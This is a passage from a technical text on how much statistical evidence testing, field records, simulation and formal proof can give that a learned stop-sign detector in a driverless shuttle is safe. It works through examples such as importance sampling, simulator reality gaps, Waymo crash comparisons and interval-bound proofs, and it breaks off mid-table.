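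In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* what engineers can infer about a system's future from a long run without failure. If engineers have no other information and treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, engineers would need to have seen it run for 99,000 hours without a failure.

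Littlewood and Strigini also considered other sources of confidence, such as the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems, and found none strong enough to support the most extreme claims. They did not rule out software this reliable. Some aircraft software may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody could have shown this by testing before it entered service.

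Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to driverless cars in 2016. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. When Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had covered 5.6 million km, Paddock said in Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* that even 16 million km would be too few for conclusions about safety.

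Testing is still useful for the shuttle. Its claimed failure rate of one in 2,000 approaches is modest because other parts of the system also help keep it safe. The classic papers show that testing alone cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. An argument for such a claim must also use other information, and its strength depends on how good that information is.

### Starting from earlier evidence

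The rule of three leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate was beforehand. But engineers can rarely justify a complete distribution, and at low failure rates its exact shape can determine the result.

In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only the part of the prior they can defend, and the method then uses the least favourable distribution that fits it. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out the idea in 2011, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

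Suppose the previous version of the detector did very well, and its successor differs only slightly. Before testing the new version, the engineers are 90% confident that it misses no more than one sign in 20,000, which is ten times better than the limit. They say nothing about the remaining 10%. In the worst case, the good detectors are all exactly at one in 20,000, where a test without misses is least likely, and the bad ones are all just over the limit, where they are hardest to catch. Write θ for the initial confidence, ε for the better rate and *p* for the limit. After *n* approaches without a miss, the engineers' confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least

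θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

With θ at 90%, this reaches 95% confidence after about 1,660 approaches instead of 5,990. With θ at 50%, it takes about 6,540 approaches, so a weak prior doesn't reduce the testing needed under such pessimistic assumptions. If the engineers started with θ at 95%, they would need no tests.

In that last case, if the engineers should honestly have started with only 70% confidence, the 1,660 approaches would leave them 83% confident, though they would report 95%. Evidence about the previous version also counts only if there is a good reason to think the new one is no worse. The reduction in testing is also too small to make extreme claims practical. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, engineers who start with 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower would still need about 830 million hours of testing.

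### Extrapolating from near misses

Crashes are rare, but vehicles fairly often brake hard to avoid them. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses unusual events to estimate how often more extreme ones will occur. Åsljung gives the example of engineers who have ten years of sea-level records and must build a barrier that will last a hundred.

For vehicles, one suitable measure is the brake threat number. It is the deceleration a vehicle needs to avoid hitting whatever is ahead, divided by the hardest braking it can manage. At 1, braking can no longer prevent a collision. Engineers choose a threshold *u*, collect every event above it, and fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the events exceed it. Under this curve, the chance that an event above *u* also exceeds a higher level *x* is

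(1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how slowly the tail dies away. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−(*x* − *u*)/σ).

Suppose the shuttle drives 100,000 km and its brake threat number exceeds 0.5 on 200 occasions. If σ is 0.08 and ξ is 0, the chance that such an event reaches 1 is about 0.2%, which implies one collision per 260,000 km. If ξ is −0.1, the estimate becomes one per 9 million km, and if ξ is 0.1, one per 64,000 km. With 200 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so it is hard to distinguish these cases from the data, though the estimates differ by a factor of about 140. A confidence interval must be wide enough to reflect this uncertainty. Even so, 100,000 km without a crash would by itself show only that the rate is below one per 33,000 km.

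Åsljung tested the method on 250,000 km of human driving, for which the results can be compared with crash statistics. Measures based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked better than measures based on the collision itself, and gave credible collision rates. But the estimated rate changed with the choice of threshold. When Åsljung fitted the curve to only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly better than average. Åsljung attributes this to their training as test drivers, which is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the drivers' skill from the effect of the threshold.

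The study covered only rear-end collisions, and nobody in it was using automated driving. More recently, *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) used several criteria together to choose the threshold and calculated the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals, from Volvo field data.

The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for following too closely, because the gap can shrink gradually. But a learned component may fail without a near miss appearing in the record. If the detector misses a stop sign, the shuttle drives into the junction without braking hard, and the record shows nothing unusual unless there is crossing traffic. The problem is worse if the threat measure depends on the same perception software, because an object that the software misses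 has no threat value. Åsljung lists the effect of sensor errors as an open question. Engineers could avoid part of the problem by measuring threats with separate sensors.

### Estimating each situation separately

Engineers can also divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and estimate the failure rate separately for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) take this approach in *CUBICS*, where they criticise the common practice of giving a learned component a single failure rate and treating every trial as independent. Their method weights the estimates by how common the situations are, as in the earlier example of low sun.

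The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs in a vehicle without controlling it. When the vehicle's situation is uncertain, the method can divide a miss among the possible situations. For example, if there is a 70% chance that it was raining when a miss occurred, the method can count 0.7 of a miss towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather.

Estimating the failure rate separately for each condition shows which conditions have had too little testing. If the shuttle's engineers test 10,000 approaches without a miss, the pooled result supports a miss rate below one in 3,300. But if only 20 of those approaches were in heavy rain after dark, they show only that the miss rate in those conditions is below 14%.

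Choosing which situations to test reduces the testing needed. If low sun affects 1% of approaches, engineers would need about 599,000 approaches in ordinary driving to get 5,990 with low sun. If they drive only when the sun is low, they need just the 5,990. When the service changes, for example because the operator extends it into the evening, they also need to collect new evidence only for the affected situations.

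The method requires knowing how common each situation is and choosing situations within which the failure rate is roughly constant. If faded signs cause the failures but the situations are defined only by weather and light, each estimate will still mix easy cases with hard ones. Finer divisions reduce this problem but need more data. Showing that the failure rate is below the shuttle's limit in each of the 1,728 combinations from the published stop-sign example would take more than ten million approaches.

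### Doubts that more tests do not remove

All these calculations treat a recorded pass as a real pass. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) propose a way to include doubts about the data. In their example, a learned component passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, so its recall is 99.5%. The 95% lower bound is about 99.44% if they consider only the number of tests. When they also allow for doubts about the labels and about how well the data represent real use, the estimate falls to 98.76%, and its lower bound is below the target.

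The calculation uses subjective logic, which the cone detector earlier also relied on. With *r* passes and *s* failures, Herd and Heinemann give the formulas as

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

For 39,800 passes and 200 failures, belief is 0.99495, disbelief is 0.00500 and uncertainty is 0.00005. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives an estimated recall of 99.5%.

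Now suppose engineers trust the data only 98.5%. They multiply belief and disbelief by 0.985 and move the remainder to uncertainty. Belief becomes 0.9800 and uncertainty 0.0151. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives 98.76%, which matches the example.

The effect on the lower bound is much larger. The uncertainty after 40,000 tests is 0.0151, the same as after about 131 tests with no doubts about the data. The 95% lower bound drops to about 97%, and no amount of further testing on the same kind of data would raise it much.

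The result depends on two judgements. Someone has to choose the 98.5%, and the formula gives the component credit for half of the uncertainty. With no credit, the estimate would be 98.0%, and if the doubtful part were assumed to be as good as the rest, it would stay at 99.5%. The 98.76% is therefore better read as a warning about how much the claim depends on data quality than as a more accurate measurement of recall.

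Experiments in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) also suggest that single-number estimates tend to overstate performance. Fraunhofer IKS, the German research institute where Herd works, describes a model with a measured recall of 98%. The conservative estimate of its recall was 96%, and about 95% once the researchers also considered how well the model's confidence scores matched its results.

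If the shuttle's engineers cannot say whether 1.5% of their evidence is sound, they cannot support a limit of 0.05%, whether they test 6,000 approaches or six million. Checking labels and photographing the route in winter would be a better use of their time than testing more approaches.

### What a driverless fleet's record supports

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough for a direct comparison with human drivers, at least for some kinds of crash. The newest figures on Waymo's safety page cover about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

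Waymo counts crashes on trips with no human driver, following federal reporting rules, and compares them with human crash rates on surface streets. According to an earlier update (Waymo, 2026), the human rates come from the same areas and period, and crashes count regardless of fault. Counting every crash avoids arguments about blame, but the taxis' record then also depends on how other people drive.

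In the latest comparison, the taxis had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. They had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag deployed, a difference of 357. These figures imply about three serious-injury crashes for the taxis and 58 for human drivers, and about 78 airbag crashes for the taxis and 435 for human drivers.

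These counts give rough confidence intervals for the reductions. If crashes are independent, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction in serious-injury crashes is between 85% and 99%. For airbag crashes, the interval is 78% to 86%. Both intervals treat the human rate as exact, although it is an estimate. Even if the true human rate were half the benchmark, the taxis would still have had at least 70% fewer serious-injury crashes.

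This is strong evidence that the fleet had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on comparable streets in those cities. Insurance claims show a similar advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with driver assistance. Comparing new taxis with old cars therefore does not explain most of the difference.

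The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. Their calculation requires 275 million miles if there are no deaths and 435 million if there is one, and the fleet has only just approached the lower figure. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison for city streets, because it includes rural roads and motorways. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and critic of the industry, argued in the Center for Auto Safety interview *Missy Cummings* that Waymo would need 250 million miles or more before it could compare itself with people, a distance it has since passed. Her objection no longer holds for injury crashes, where the difference is too large to be chance, but it still applies to deaths.

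The average driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A fleet could beat that average and still do worse than a careful, sober driver, and the comparison does not show whether this is true of Waymo's fleet.

The assumption that the system stays unchanged does not hold here either, because Waymo kept changing its software while the fleet covered these miles. The record describes a series of versions, so it supports the claim that the company's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far. Applying it to the next version requires an argument that the next release will be no worse than the earlier ones. Quartz (2026) also notes that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the result does not apply to unmapped roads.

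A crash rate also doesn't measure how well any one component works. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that Waymo's largest crash reduction over its first 56.7 million miles was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which a missed stop sign might cause. The reduction could come from excellent sign detection, maps that already contain the signs, or careful driving around other traffic. Engineers who wanted to use the same detector in the shuttle would still have to test it on the shuttle's own approaches to stop signs.

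## Scenario tests and simulation

Suppose that on one approach in 1,000, a parked delivery van hides a stop sign until the shuttle is close. Engineers who wait for this on the road will see it about six times in 6,000 approaches. If they park a van there themselves, or put one in a simulator, they can test the situation as often as they like. In a simulator they can also add a cyclist crossing behind the van without putting anyone in danger.

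In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations, so the results do not directly give a failure rate for the service. To calculate one, they need to know how often each situation occurs. If they used a simulator, they also need evidence that it behaves enough like real roads.

### From the operating domain to a test

Engineers begin with a structured description of the operating domain. ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), divides this description into three main groups: scenery (everything that does not move, such as junctions and signs), environmental conditions (such as rain and light), and dynamic elements (the vehicle and other road users). The standard does not cover test procedures, but a 2022 ISO draft explains how to get from the domain to a scenario, which adds what road users do to the conditions listed in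 the domain. The draft also calls for tests outside the domain, so the shuttle's engineers might check what happens if thick fog forms halfway along the route.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) describe four levels of detail for a scenario. For the van, they might look like this:

- Functional: A parked van hides the stop sign until the shuttle is close.
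- Abstract: The same description in a format that software can read.
- Logical: The shuttle travels at 20–50 km/h, and the sign comes into view 20–80 metres ahead.
- Concrete: The shuttle travels at 50 km/h, and the sign comes into view 55 metres ahead.

In the concrete scenario, the shuttle needs 39 metres to stop gently, so the detector gets only 11 frames before the braking point, but it must detect the object in 15. The shuttle will have to brake harder or slow down when something blocks its view.

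Experts can write functional scenarios, or software can extract them from recorded traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that experts' scenarios may be unrealistic, and that a catalogue extracted from recordings by machine learning can be only as complete as the recordings.

### Weighting the results

The overall failure rate is the sum of *wᵢθᵢ* over all scenarios, where *wᵢ* is the share of scenario *i* in service and *θᵢ* is the failure rate within it, as in the earlier calculation for low sun. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, also considers severity. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), it combines how often a truck meets a scenario, how likely a collision then is, and how bad the collision would be.

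Importance sampling extends this idea to individual tests. Engineers draw test cases from a distribution *q* that makes dangerous cases common, and then weight each failure by *p*/*q*, where *p* is how common the case is in service. With *N* tests, the estimated failure rate is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all tests *x* that failed.

Suppose the detector misses the sign on 20% of approaches where a van hides it, and never otherwise. The true miss rate is then 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000 approaches. The table compares 10,000 ordinary random runs with 10,000 runs, half of which include the van.

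| | Random runs | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a van | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected misses | 2 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each miss | 1 | 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 |
| Estimated miss rate | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Standard error | 71% of the estimate | 3% of the estimate |

Random testing would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

This estimate is accurate only if the engineers know how often vans hide the sign. If the true figure is one approach in 200, the detector misses one sign in 1,000, which is twice the shuttle's limit. The calculation would still give one in 5,000 with a standard error of 3%, and more simulated runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate. Suppose the engineers got their figure by watching 2,000 real approaches and seeing a van hide the sign in two of them. That count is consistent with anything from one van in about 8,300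 approaches to one in 280, so the miss rate could be anywhere from one in 41,000 to one in 1,400. The engineers would learn more about the miss rate by watching more real approaches than by running more simulations.

Conditions can also occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches and a delivery van is present on 0.1%, multiplying the two gives one approach in 100,000 with both. But if half of the approaches with a van happen when the sun is low, both conditions occur on one approach in 2,000. ISO 21448 requires engineers to consider such dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains.

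The estimate also depends on the choice of *q*. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that *q* must cover every region where failures occur. If the engineers never simulate a van in low sun, no weighting can restore the missing failures. If they simulate it too rarely, each failure gets a very large weight and makes the estimate jump. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that such uneven weights make the results inaccurate.

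### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Engineers often want to find failures so that they can fix them. A search program can run one test, measure how close the shuttle came to a collision, and change the van's speed or position to make a collision more likely in the next test.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learning-based methods to a commercial driverless truck system. Both found rare failures in simulation where ordinary random testing found none. The paper then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, so that engineers could reproduce the same kind of failure in other scenarios.

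A search that finds 500 failures in 1,000 tests does not show a failure rate of 50%, because it was designed to find failures. Finding none does not show that the rate is low, either. If 10,000 random approaches produced no miss, the zero-failure formula would put the rate below one in 3,300. But a search chooses each test based on earlier results, so its 10,000 tests may all fall in a small part of the range, far from the failures. Engineers can estimate a rate from a search only if they know how likely each test was to be chosen, so that they can weight the results. Otherwise, they can at least plant known faults in the software and check that the search finds them.

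Waymo uses a library of collision-avoidance scenarios to check that its vehicle responds well to a representative set of dangerous situations. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) says the aim is not to estimate a crash rate.

Deliberate tests are not always the better way to find the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these faults could improve safety less than fixing one that causes failures often.

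They also show that the best method depends on where the fault is. Suppose engineers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 scenarios, so that each gets 100, and only one scenario can trigger a certain fault. If that scenario makes up 0.1% of driving, random testing would give it only about ten tests, so the equal split is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 20% of driving, random testing would give it about 2,000 and be more likely to find the fault.

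### What a simulator has to get right

A simulator can hide failures that would happen on the road, which gives false confidence, or produce failures that would not happen there, which wastes engineers' time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) divides a test set-up into six parts that may each be real or simulated: the road and weather, other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the vehicle's position, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer that runs the driving software.

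In the van scenario, a camera model without glare could make the sign too easy to see, and tyres with too much grip could make the shuttle stop too soon. Simulated road users are harder to check because real ones react to the shuttle. A replayed recording of a cyclist will follow the same path even when a new version of the shuttle brakes earlier. If engineers instead program the cyclist to give way every time, the simulation will avoid collisions that a real cyclist might not prevent.

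Regulators now require evidence about simulators. Rules the European Union adopted in 2022 include criteria for assessing manufacturers' virtual test results, and UN News (2026) reports that new global rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. But *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five approaches to assessing credibility and found that they rely largely on what suppliers report about their own models. The approaches also assess each model separately, although a good camera model and a good tyre model could still produce wrong results together, for instance if the image reaches the driving software too late.

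The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in reality and in simulation. Engineers can give the real and simulated vehicles the same commands and compare their paths, or give the detector a real image and a simulated one of the same scene. They should compare the results pair by pair. If five of 100 approaches fail in reality and five fail in simulation, the failure rates match, but the failures could be on ten different approaches, in which case the simulation reproduced none of the real failures.

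Synthetic test data need the same check. In the published stop-sign example, the team added artificial rain to its photographs. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated rain must be validated against real data, as well as being controllable and repeatable. The shuttle's engineers could photograph each sign dry and in real rain, add artificial rain to the dry pictures, and see whether the detector misses the same signs in real and artificial rain.

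### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) makes this comparison with a small model car on indoor tracks. It tests two driving systems. One is a neural network trained on about 180,000 real images from the first room to turn camera images into driving commands. The other is a modular system that finds obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them.

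Each driver ran on the real track and in a simulated copy of it. Two mixed set-ups used the real car. One gave the driver only simulated sensor data, and the other gave it real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

| Test | Real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
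| Neural network, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator therefore raised false alarms about the neural network in one room and gave false confidence in another. On an easier course in the first room, neither driver failed in any set-up, so a team that checked its simulator only there would have found nothing wrong.

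The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. Given the same commands, it travelled 30% too far, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. But the neural network did no better with the real car while the images were still simulated. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions in place of its own obstacle detection, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded. Perception had caused the failures, which had not appeared in simulation because the simulated obstacles were too easy to detect.

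The experiment was small, and a model car indoors differs greatly from a shuttle in traffic. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a failure rate from 16% to 84%, so the exact match in the last column is partly luck. The results that went from no failures to failure in every run are more convincing. They suggest that the shuttle's engineers should add a virtual van to real camera images from the route before they build a simulated town.

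Few studies of the gap between simulation and reality follow it all the way from sensor data to the test result. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covered 235 studies of the gap, and only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the simulated images look cannot show whether their difference from real images changes the result of a test.

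### Simulators that are themselves learned

Some simulators now use machine learning to create their images. A neural renderer reconstructs a recorded street and shows it from new positions, while a world model predicts what the cameras would see after each action. Both can look very realistic, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that an image is still synthetic even if a model learned its appearance from real recordings. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few signs behind vans, so a world model trained on them may be least accurate in the rare situations that engineers most want to test. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) asks when a world model's test results should be accepted as evidence at all.

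As described earlier, leaving Pittsburgh out of the training data did no harm in tests on computer-rendered scenes but lowered scores on recorded ones. The tests used different models, so the rendering may not be the cause of the difference. Finding out would require running the same models on rendered and recorded versions of the same scenes.

### What error bound engineers can claim

Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if, at a set confidence level, its estimated failure rate is within a set tolerance of the real one. In their invented example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the confidence level is 95%.

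The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated tests (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, which gives only 83% confidence that the true difference is within the tolerance. With 4,000 simulated tests and 102 near misses, the confidence is 91%. Engineers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 tests, which is just enough to pass. They then run 50,000 simulated tests and estimate a rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

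That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. With a tolerance of 2 points, the rate on the road could still be almost 5%. The 500 road tests had already given an upper limit of 5% without any simulation, so the 50,000 simulated tests added almost nothing to the claim about the road. Zhao and colleagues accept that passing the check on a small real sample does not prove a simulator accurate. They say trust in it must also come from the quality of its physical models and how its developers built it.

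The problem is worse for rare failures. If the shuttle's detector is close to its limit of one miss in 2,000, measuring the real rate to within half that limit takes about 31,000 real approaches, compared with about 6,000 to test the limit directly.

Engineers can do much better by checking the simulator within a difficult scenario. If the detector misses 20% of signs behind vans, about 250 real runs with a parked van measure that rate to within 5 points. Because vans affect only one approach in 1,000, a 5-point error changes the overall miss rate by one in 20,000. The engineers can then use the simulator for variations between those they checked. They have no measured error bound for a situation unlike any of them, such as the same van in snow.

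### Whether a catalogue can be complete

These methods don't help with scenarios missing from the catalogue. ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

Koopman doubts that engineers can find enough of the unknown scenarios. In a 2018 talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, he imagined a vehicle that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and covers a billion miles in testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each will turn up about ten times, and engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, testing will reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those will extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.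 *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that when there are so many kinds of surprise, finding enough hazards for high confidence may cost too much, even if the vehicle handles every known one.

Many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. The vehicle should stop at the fixed sign and drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but at the loose sign it should wait until the worker turns the sign round. He argues that the main question is whether people can accept the risk from cases that engineers have not found.

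The test record can help to answer this. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that new discoveries can slow down long before they run out. The useful number is how many types have appeared exactly once. If *n* observations include *f*₁ such types, the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is about

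*f*₁ / *n*.

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It works because, if we remove one observation from the record at random, the chance that it was the only one of its type, and so would be new to the rest of the record, is exactly *f*₁/*n*.

The estimate can distinguish Koopman's two cases, which each produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost none will have appeared only once, so the next surprise will probably be of a familiar kind. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be the only one of their kind, so the next has a 99% chance of being of a new kind.

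Suppose the shuttle's engineers sort 10,000 ordinary approaches into types, and 40 types appear only once. About one later approach in 250 will then be of a new type. Even if the detector never misses a sign in approaches of a known type, it must miss at most one in eight in approaches of a new type to stay within its limit of one in 2,000. To forecast how many new types another 10,000 approaches will reveal, the engineers can use the Good–Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes alongside Good–Turing. It is the number of types seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on.

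These estimates depend on what counts as a type. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from German highways into categories. They then added an imaginary category that occurs once in 1,000 scenes, and calculated how many scenes it would take to see every category at least once with 95% confidence. The result was 3,853 scenes for 64 categories and 29,986 for 128, because some of the finer categories were very rare. The 9,841 recorded scenes would therefore be more than enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128.

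Two features of the study also limit what it shows about unknown situations. The researchers balanced the data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of a real highway. Their network assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so it would put a new situation in a familiar category.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of the operating domain falls into types with fewer than five examples. With finely defined types, the estimate was about 95% both for data from body-worn motion sensors and for hospital records. The paper treats this agreement as evidence of a general problem. But the hospital data covered only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis code, so it is not surprising that most codes had few examples. A better rule for the shuttle would be to separate two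 situations only if the difference could change what the detector reports or what the shuttle should do.

A catalogue, however long, therefore cannot by itself support a claim about unknown situations, but a record of how often new types appear in ordinary driving can support a limited one. The record has to come from a random sample of driving, because a search for unusual cases would inflate the number of types seen once, and someone has to notice when a situation is new. The resulting estimate of how often new situations will occur applies only while the roads stay much the same, and it does not cover how dangerous those situations will be.

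Some of this uncertainty will remain when vehicles enter service. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the European Union's approval rules never resolve it and that they make the public subjects in a continuing experiment. If manufacturers had to report how often their vehicles encountered new types of situation, regulators could at least judge the size of that experiment before allowing it.

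## Mathematical proof and other analysis of the trained model

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can rule out failures across a range of inputs, including those nobody has tried. To verify a neural network formally, engineers prove that for every input in a defined set, the output stays within defined limits. They don't need to know how common each input is, but they have to write both the set and the limits as formulas.

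### A proof by hand

The earlier toy detector took two inputs between 0 and 1: *r*, how red an object is, and *o*, how closely its outline matches an octagon. Suppose it now has two units:

*h*₁ = max(0, *r* + *o* − 1)
*h*₂ = max(0, *r* − *o*)

The output is *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂, and the detector reports a stop sign if *y* is at least 0.5. The second unit lowers *y* for objects that are redder than they are octagonal, such as pillar boxes.

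The claim to prove is that the detector reports every object for which *r* and *o* are both between 0.8 and 1. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Here *r* + *o* − 1 is between 0.6 and 1, so *h*₁ is too. Because *r* − *o* is between −0.2 and 0.2, *h*₂ is between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is too low to prove the claim.

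The claim is still true. The calculation combined the lowest *h*₁, which requires *r* to be 0.8, with the highest *h*₂, which requires *r* to be 1. No object can have both values, and the true minimum of *y* is 0.6.

Splitting the range solves the problem. If *r* is between 0.8 and 0.9, *h*₁ is at least 0.6 and *h*₂ at most 0.1. If *r* is between 0.9 and 1, *h*₁ is at least 0.7 and *h*₂ at most 0.2. In both cases *y* is at least 0.5, which completes the proof.

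The bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose one extra layer computes the sum and difference of *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the next recovers *h*₁ and *h*₂ by halving the sum and difference of those results. Together, the two layers leave *h*₁ and *h*₂ unchanged, but their ranges widen because interval bounds treat the inputs to each layer as independent.

| Extra layers | Range for *h*₁ | Range for *h*₂ | Lower bound on *y* | True minimum of *y* |
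|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

### Exact and approximate methods

Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU unit either passes its total on or outputs zero. When each unit's behaviour is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula whose minimum is easy to calculate. In the toy detector, *h*₁ is always positive in the chosen range, while *h*₂ is positive only if *r* is greater than *o*, so there are two cases. The minimum is 0.6 in both. With *n* undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so exact methods can take far too long.

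Approximate methods are faster and, if the tool is correct, never prove a false claim, but they may fail to prove a true one, as the intervals did. A better approximation than intervals bounds each unit with a formula in the inputs. In the example, *h*₂ is never more than 0.5(*r* − *o*) + 0.1, so *y* is at least 0.5*r* + 1.5*o* − 1.1. The lowest value of that formula is 0.5, which proves the claim without splitting. The best current tools calculate such linear bounds on graphics processors and split the problem only where the bounds are inconclusive, an approach called branch and bound.

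The early test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers had trained 45 neural networks to replace its large lookup tables. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties that the networks should have. One is that a network should not report that the way is clear if another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

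Tools now settle all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools proved the property for 139 combinations and refuted it for the other 47 by finding an input that breaks it, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### What the tools can now handle

The competition grew from 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 30 in 2026. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part. The table shows some of its results.

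| Network | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
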